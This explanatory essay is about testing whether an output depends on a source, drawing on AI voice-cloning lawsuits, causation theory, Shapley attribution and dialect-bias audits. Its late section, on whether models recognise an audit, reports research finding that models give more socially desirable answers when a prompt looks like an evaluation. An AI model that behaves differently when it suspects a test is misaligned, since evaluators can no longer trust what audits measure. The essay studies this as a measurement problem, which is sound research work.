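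Records of how the AI voice was made could show whether it came from the actor or from Greene. Google could produce the actor's contract, the original studio recordings and the steps that turned them into the AI voice. Greene's side could look for his broadcasts in the training data, or for an instruction to find someone who sounded like him. A distinctive slip from one of his programmes, reproduced with the same timing, would be stronger evidence than a general resemblance, much as a long word-for-word passage is stronger evidence of copying than a similar plot.

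### When imitation is enough

A court can sometimes find that a company unlawfully imitated a voice without determining whose recordings it used. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford had a licence to use a song that Bette Midler had recorded, but Midler would not sing it for a car commercial. The advertisers hired another singer and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. A federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product can be unlawful in California. Four years later, in *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, the same court upheld most of an award of more than $2 million to the singer Tom Waits after Frito-Lay hired an imitator for a radio commercial.

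Neither commercial contained a recording of the person who sued. But the Midler commercial clearly depended on her, since the hired singer would have performed it differently if Midler's record had sounded different. An AI voice could resemble Greene's because the developer used his recordings, because an actor imitated him, or because an actor happened to sound like him. A similarity score can't be used to determine which of these happened. Under *Midler*, Google could be liable in either of the first two cases, while an accidental resemblance would not be deliberate imitation. Hiring an actor is therefore a good answer to the claim that Google trained on Greene's voice, but it doesn't fully answer his lawsuit, because the actor could have imitated him.

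The distinction could still matter for one of his claims. Greene relies on both the judge-made rule from *Midler* and California Civil Code section 3344, which protects a person's voice and likeness. In *Midler*, the court rejected the statutory claim because the voice in the commercial belonged to the other singer. It also read "likeness" to mean a visual image. A judge who followed that reading would need to know whether the AI host was made from Greene's own voice. California's courts don't have to follow it, because *Midler* is a federal court's interpretation of state law.

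Google first tried to have a federal court decide the case, arguing that Greene was complaining about copied recordings, which would bring his claims under federal copyright law. In July 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to state court (*Greene v. Google LLC*, 2026). Judge Charles Breyer wrote that the claims concern the output's resemblance to Greene, not the recordings that went into the software. Google had argued that *Midler* was different because a human did the mimicking there, but Breyer found that the principle covers voice imitation in general.

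Proof of training could even create a problem for Greene. Breyer noted that copyright law would override his unfair competition claim if it were based on the copying itself. But a claim that the voice imitates him can go ahead without any finding about the training data.

Google then filed a demurrer in the state court, arguing that the complaint had no legal basis. A judge overruled it, Coats (2026) reported on 29 October in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, so the case can proceed. But a judge deciding a demurrer assumes the alleged facts are true, so the judge did not endorse the forensic company's score.

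### Whether listeners recognise the voice

If the case depends on imitation, listeners' judgments may matter more than software analysis. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, told the *Post* that Greene need not show that Google trained on his voice or that the two voices are identical. Greene would have to show that enough listeners believe the voice is his to affect his reputation or his opportunities to earn money from his voice.

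Greene has emails from friends and colleagues, social media posts and a review that said one host sounded "eerily like" him. The podcaster Mike Pesca, a former colleague, recognised him immediately. This is evidence that some people recognised him, but people who noticed no resemblance had no reason to write to him. Other listeners named the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or *Armchair Expert*, a comedy podcast co-hosted by Dax Shepard.

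A survey could estimate how many listeners name Greene because of the voice and how many guess him for other reasons. The researcher would play the AI host to people who hadn't heard of the dispute and ask whether they recognised the speaker, without suggesting any names. Another group would hear a different male AI voice read the same script. Suppose 30% of the first group and 12% of the second named Greene. The 12% would reflect guesses prompted by the script or the public-radio style, so the voice itself would account for the other 18 percentage points. The survey could show that listeners mistake the host for Greene, but not whether Google intended them to.

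### When the company admittedly had the recordings

In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), the link between the person and the AI voice is much clearer. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage supplied recordings for what they understood to be other purposes. They allege that Lovo, which sells AI voices, used those recordings to train its voice generator and sold clones of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors can point to particular recordings that Lovo obtained, so they don't have to infer from a resemblance that it had access to their voices.

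In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan allowed the actors to pursue claims against Lovo for breach of contract and under New York's consumer-protection and right-of-publicity laws, but dismissed their trademark claims, according to *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

The copyright claims show why the route matters. Oetken let a claim over the use of an actual recording proceed. He dismissed the claim that training infringed copyright, but allowed the actors to plead it again. He also rejected the claim that the clones themselves infringed. Copyright in a sound recording doesn't cover a new recording that merely imitates it, so even a perfect similarity score would not have made that claim succeed. According to MLex's *Lovo escapes copyright, trademark claims over AI-powered voice product* (2025), Oetken added that this did not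 leave the actors "without remedy", since New York's Civil Rights Law covers the misappropriation of a voice.

The evidence may never be tested in court. Lovo filed for bankruptcy, and in May 2026 Oetken paused the case shortly before a hearing on another motion to dismiss, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026).

Other voice professionals are suing over the use of their voices to develop technology, rather than over output that sounds like them. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) describes cases in which book narrators and others allege that the two companies used their voices to develop AI systems or other voice technology. In the summer of 2026, both companies asked federal judges to dismiss the cases. A model trained on thousands of narrators may sound like none of them, so a low similarity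 score would not show that a company had left a particular narrator's recordings out of the training data.

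## When does an output depend on a source although the swap changes nothing?

A source may have influenced an output even if changing the source leaves the output the same. In an invented example, Marta Olsen's prize appears in both her CV and a laboratory newsletter, and the head of the laboratory gives a model both documents when asking for a reference letter. The prize appears in 90% of the letters. That figure stays the same when the head deletes the prize from either document alone, but falls to zero when the head deletes it from both.

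Removing one document at a time does not reveal the dependence, as with Marta's paper and its preprint. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has two causes and either alone would have been enough.

### How often a second copy hides the effect

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often needed facts are repeated in long documents with charts and tables. One of their questions asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. Of 154 questions from a standard test set, 19.5% had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the places the test's makers had marked. A check by two human reviewers suggested the true share is nearer a third.

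The researchers then covered the marked place with a grey box and repeated the questions that each of four models had answered correctly and whose fact also appeared elsewhere in the prompt. Between 76% and 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when the researchers covered every copy. A tester who covered only the marked place would therefore have missed the dependence for 41% to 56% of the answers. Covering random lines of the same total area changed at most about 10% of the answers. The percentages are imprecise because each model supplied only 25 to 32 such answers, but the effect was large in all four, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

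Finding every copy is much harder in training data. In one experiment in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, removing every training document marked as supporting 50 facts lowered a model's accuracy on those facts by only nine percentage points.

Covering all the copies shows that the answer depends on the fact, but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, it can't show which copy the model used.

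### Lewis on causes and their backups

The philosopher David Lewis proposed the best-known account of causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), his 1973 theory starts from causal dependence, in which an event e depends on an event c if e would not have happened without c. A substitution test checks for this dependence, but Lewis saw that dependence alone was not enough to define causation.

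Suppose the laboratory uses a program to collect facts for the letter. The program searches the CV first. If it finds a prize, it passes the sentence from the CV to the language model and discards the newsletter unread. If it finds none, it searches the newsletter. When the prize is in both, the CV causes the letter to mention it, and the newsletter is not used. But deleting the prize from the CV would change nothing, because the program would then find it in the newsletter. This is pre-emption, in which one cause acts and stops a backup from acting.

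Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of dependence. The program passes on the sentence from the CV only because the CV lists the prize. By then it has discarded the newsletter, so without that sentence the letter would not mention the prize. Each step depends on the one before, so the CV is a cause. No such chain leads from the newsletter to the letter.

The solution fails if the program searches both documents at once and uses whichever result arrives first. Suppose the CV's result arrives first. Without it, the program would have used the newsletter's result a moment later, so no step between the CV and the letter was necessary. Philosophers usually illustrate this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been.

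In 2000 Lewis offered a new theory based on influence, in which a cause affects whether, when and how its effect happens. If the head changed the prize's name in the CV, the letter would contain the changed name, but the same edit to the newsletter would not change the letter. This is a reason for testers to alter a fact as well as delete it. One difficulty with the theory is that it counts anything that slightly delays an event as a cause of that event.

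When both documents go straight into the prompt and the model draws on both, neither pre-empts the other. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people had no clear judgment about them.

### Halpern and Pearl's repair

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl start by writing down how each part of a system depends on the others. For the program that searches both documents at once, the equations are

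CV used = CV lists the prize

Newsletter used = newsletter lists the prize AND NOT CV used

Letter mentions the prize = CV used OR newsletter used

In the actual case, both documents list the prize and the program uses the CV. The test for the CV holds "newsletter used" at its actual value, "no", and deletes the prize from the CV. The letter then doesn't mention the prize, so the CV was a cause. The test for the newsletter deletes the prize there instead. The letter still mentions the prize, whichever other values the test holds fixed, so the newsletter was not a cause.

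Freezing other variables at their actual values doesn't help when the model draws on both documents, because both list the prize. Halpern and Pearl's original definition and their later update also allow values that differ from the actual ones, within limits. We can therefore suppose that the newsletter omits the prize and then test the CV, which makes each document a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows only actual values, so the two documents together are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern sees arguments for both verdicts. The original definition matches the common view that each document was a cause, while the newer one distinguishes a case where either document is enough from a case where the letter needs both.

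These definitions require knowledge that an outsider rarely has. Halpern and Pearl stress in *Causes and Explanations* that a causal claim depends on how the system is modelled, and that two closely related models can lead to opposite conclusions. The program that stops after reading the CV, the program that takes the first result and the language model that reads everything would all produce the head's results of 90%, 90%, 90% and none, so the head could not distinguish them by deleting any set of sources. The head would need the program's log to find out whether it used the newsletter.

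### Sharing the credit

Sometimes the tester wants to score each document's contribution, for instance to pay publishers whose articles a search engine used. The effect of removing one document is a poor basis for payment, because both owners in Marta's case would get nothing. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes the same problem in teams of AI agents, where removing any one agent appears to make no difference to the team's performance if every agent has an identical clone.

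The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages over every order in which the documents could arrive. A document's credit is

φ(document) = average over all orders of [v(earlier documents and this one) − v(earlier documents)]

where v is the result with only those documents available. If the CV arrives first, it raises the share of letters mentioning the prize from 0% to 90%. If it arrives second, it adds nothing. Its credit is the average, 45 points, and the newsletter's is the same. The two credits add up to the full 90 points.

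| How the documents contribute | Loss from removing the CV | Loss from removing the newsletter | Shapley credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | CV 45, newsletter 45 |
| The letter needs both | 90 | 90 | CV 45, newsletter 45 |
| Only the CV matters | 90 | 0 | CV 90, newsletter 0 |

Shapley values are identical in the top two rows, so they can't show whether the documents duplicate or complete each other. Single removals distinguish these cases, but their credits add up to 0 when the documents duplicate each other and 180 when they complete each other. The tester should therefore report both Shapley values and single-removal results. Shapley credit also shrinks as the number of copies grows. If ten documents each listed the prize, each would get nine points.

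An exact calculation needs a result for every subset of the documents, and the number of subsets grows quickly. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets and 20 have more than a million. If the head generated 100 letters for each subset of ten documents, the total would be 102,400. Sampling noise also makes the credits vary between runs. *llmSHAP* (2025) finds that repeating each run makes the credits more stable but doesn't guarantee that they add up to the total.

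In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) used 100 search questions, with ten documents each, to test estimates that need less computation. For each question, they found the pair of documents whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's original answer. With Mistral 7B, the two documents with the highest exact Shapley values matched 80% of the documents in those pairs. *ContextCite*, which removes random subsets, matched 73% with 32 subsets and 80% with 100. Removing one document at a time matched 57%.

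When two documents were near-duplicates, whichever came first in the prompt got more credit, even after the researchers swapped them. In their example, the model also copied the wording of whichever document came first. Because the scores measure the probability of that exact wording, the extra credit may be partly deserved.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) avoids the repeated runs. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each document supports each point, and a short calculation then gives exact Shapley values for those ratings. The method used less than 6% of the tokens needed for the full calculation. But it doesn't test what the model would have written without a document, so a document can get credit for supporting the answer even if it didn't cause it.

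### The same problem in court

US employment law has one causation test that can fail when causes are redundant and another designed to handle them. The US Supreme Court used the first in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The law forbids discrimination "because of" sex, and the court read this as requiring but-for causation, which a judge tests by changing "one thing at a time" to "see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes. If a crash happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, both failures caused it. An employer therefore can't escape liability by pointing to another factor that contributed.

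The court's own example was a kind of substitution test. It compared two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and otherwise alike. If the employer fires only the man, his sex made the difference. A dissenting justice objected that the two also differ in sexual orientation, so the swap changes two things at once.

But-for causation fails when two reasons were each sufficient. Imagine software that scores job applicants and deducts 10 points for a Black-sounding name. An applicant with such a name loses another 50 points for lacking a required certificate, which would have led to rejection under any name. Changing the name doesn't change the decision, so the name was not a but-for cause of it.

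Under a 1991 amendment to Title VII, an employee can also establish a violation by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can't award damages or order the employer to hire the person, but it can still order the employer to change its conduct and pay legal fees. However, the Supreme Court requires but-for causation for race claims under Section 1981, an older civil rights law, according to the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*.

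A swap that reverses the decision is good evidence under either standard. If the decision stays the same, the applicant could still support a motivating-factor claim by showing that the name lowered the score. If the score is hidden, an expert could add the certificate to both versions and swap the name again. Halpern and Pearl's original definition allows this test of the name in a situation that differs from the actual one. However, the software may have rejected everyone without a certificate before it processed any names. The expert's test would give the same result even though the name played no part in this decision, so only the software's records could show whether that happened.

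Randomness makes but-for causation hard to prove for one person. Suppose a model accepts 20% of applicants under Marta's name and 35% under Peter's. Of every 100 applicants named Marta, it rejects 80. Under Peter's name, it would have accepted between 15 and 35 of those 80, depending on how the random draws under the two names are correlated. The chance that the name caused a particular rejection is therefore between 19% and 44%. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so these figures alone would not prove a rejected applicant's case, even though the model disadvantages women.

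### Influence through another channel

A name is only one of the signals a model can respond to. If Marta's CV mentions a women's chemistry society, changing her first name to Peter may leave her gender obvious. A model whose output stays the same when the stated group is changed may still respond to how members of that group write.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed this for race in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Gupta's *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* reports that models asked directly about Black people produced words such as "brilliant" and "intelligent". When the researchers instead gave the models text in African American English without mentioning race, the models described the writer with words such as "suspicious" and "ignorant". An auditor who only stated each person's race would have missed this prejudice. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4,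 according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* explains that training with human feedback had reduced the open racism but not the prejudice against the dialect.

Later studies also find that dialect matters, though not always to the speaker's disadvantage. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) collected over 24,000 responses from two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models refused more requests when the prompt said the user was Black. When the prompt was written in African American English, they refused almost none, but their answers on sensitive subjects were more negative.

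The researchers used one phrasing to represent the whole dialect, and they wrote it with help from a language model. The prompt began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the models may have responded to the casual tone rather than the dialect. A fairer comparison would include an equally casual prompt in another variety of English.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) compares judgments about housing across Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and finds bias related to both race and the prestige of the language variety. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger bias when models compare texts directly, so an auditor who shows a model one text at a time may underestimate the bias that arises when an employer asks it to rank applicants.

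### Effects that cancel and swaps that change too little

Opposite effects can cancel in an average, as they did for gender among employers. If a model refuses six percentage points more requests when users state their race and six points fewer when they write in dialect, a test that pools the two will show no average effect.

Effects can also cancel within a single case. A degree from a famous university might make a model rate an applicant as more capable but less likely to accept a modest job. If the two effects are equally strong, swapping the university won't change the recommendation. The auditor can separate them by stating in both versions that the applicant has already agreed to take the job, which should block the second effect.

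Some swaps change nothing because the replacement carries the same information as the original. Replacing Harvard with Stanford compares one famous university with another, so it can't show whether the model favours famous universities. Some philosophers hold that whether one event causes another depends on the alternative it is compared with. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it made no difference. A null result for Harvard should likewise be reported with its alternative, as in "Harvard rather than Stanford had no detectable effect".

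### Do models recognise an audit?

A model's bias might also not show because the prompt looks like a test. Two CVs that differ only in a name resemble many published fairness tests, which developers may have used in training. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier audits reached contradictory conclusions, sometimes about the same models, and suggests that this effect is part of the reason. It cites Gao and Kreiss (2025), who found that prompts resembling an evaluation drew more socially desirable answers on gender.

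In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models can often recognise tests in general, but warn that the measurements are fragile. The same question can lead one model to identify tests reliably and another to do little better than chance. The rankings also depend on which model wrote the conversations that stand in for ordinary use.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's answer. *Value Leakage* (2026) tried to measure the effect of recognising a test in a betting task about donations, where a model's own values can bias its answers. The bias fell sharply when each prompt began with a sentence saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. Without that sentence, most models gave little or no sign of suspecting a test, although the published summaries of their reasoning may omit such remarks.

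This is good evidence that telling a model about a test can reduce a measured bias, but weaker evidence that models recognize name-swap audits unprompted and behave better as a result. The added sentence may work just as an instruction to be careful, and the bias in that task was unrelated to race or gender. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps with realistic hiring prompts, which would fit models recognizing the less realistic audits, but the extra context could have changed the decisions for other reasons.

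### Finding dependence that a single swap misses

When several documents may contain the same fact, the tester can remove each one alone and also supply each one alone. With ten documents, that takes 20 conditions, plus one with all the documents and one with none. Removing Marta's CV alone changes nothing, but supplying it alone puts the prize in the output, so the CV is sufficient but not necessary. Testing every combination of the ten documents would take 1,024 conditions instead of 22. The smaller set can miss dependence on combinations, for example when the answer needs two facts and each appears in two documents.

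Software can help find the copies. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for passages that stated the same fact, then covered them all together. For each of three models, this had 78% of the effect of covering every copy the researchers knew of. Covering every passage that contained the same number or phrase worked at least as well, but it covered three times as much of the page. Removing more text can itself change an answer, so the tester should also remove the same amount of unrelated text as a control.

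If the model could produce the fact from its training alone, the tester should put the same plausible false value in all the copies instead of removing them.

In a fairness audit, the auditor can change the signals of group membership together. This takes four versions of Marta's CV: one with her name and the women's society, one with only her name, one with only the society, and one with neither. A man's name and a neutral society replace the missing signals. If the model gives the same score whenever at least one signal is present and a different score when both are gone, either signal is enough to produce the effect, so removing only one doesn't reveal it. The auditor can test dialect in the same way by rewriting the covering letter and leaving the CV unchanged.

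To catch effects that cancel out, the auditor should report results for subgroups chosen in advance and how much scores change in either direction, compared with a paraphrase baseline. The size of these changes can reveal opposite effects in subgroups nobody thought to check and shifts too small to flip an answer.

Prompts taken from real use, with one version per conversation, give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) takes a similar approach by hiding the list of possible answers and having models give their reasons before taking a position. The auditor can check whether recognizing the test affects the output by running the same swap in a realistic prompt, in a bare template, and in the realistic prompt with a sentence announcing a test. If the gap between groups shrinks only when the test is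 announced, the realistic prompt probably did not reveal the test.
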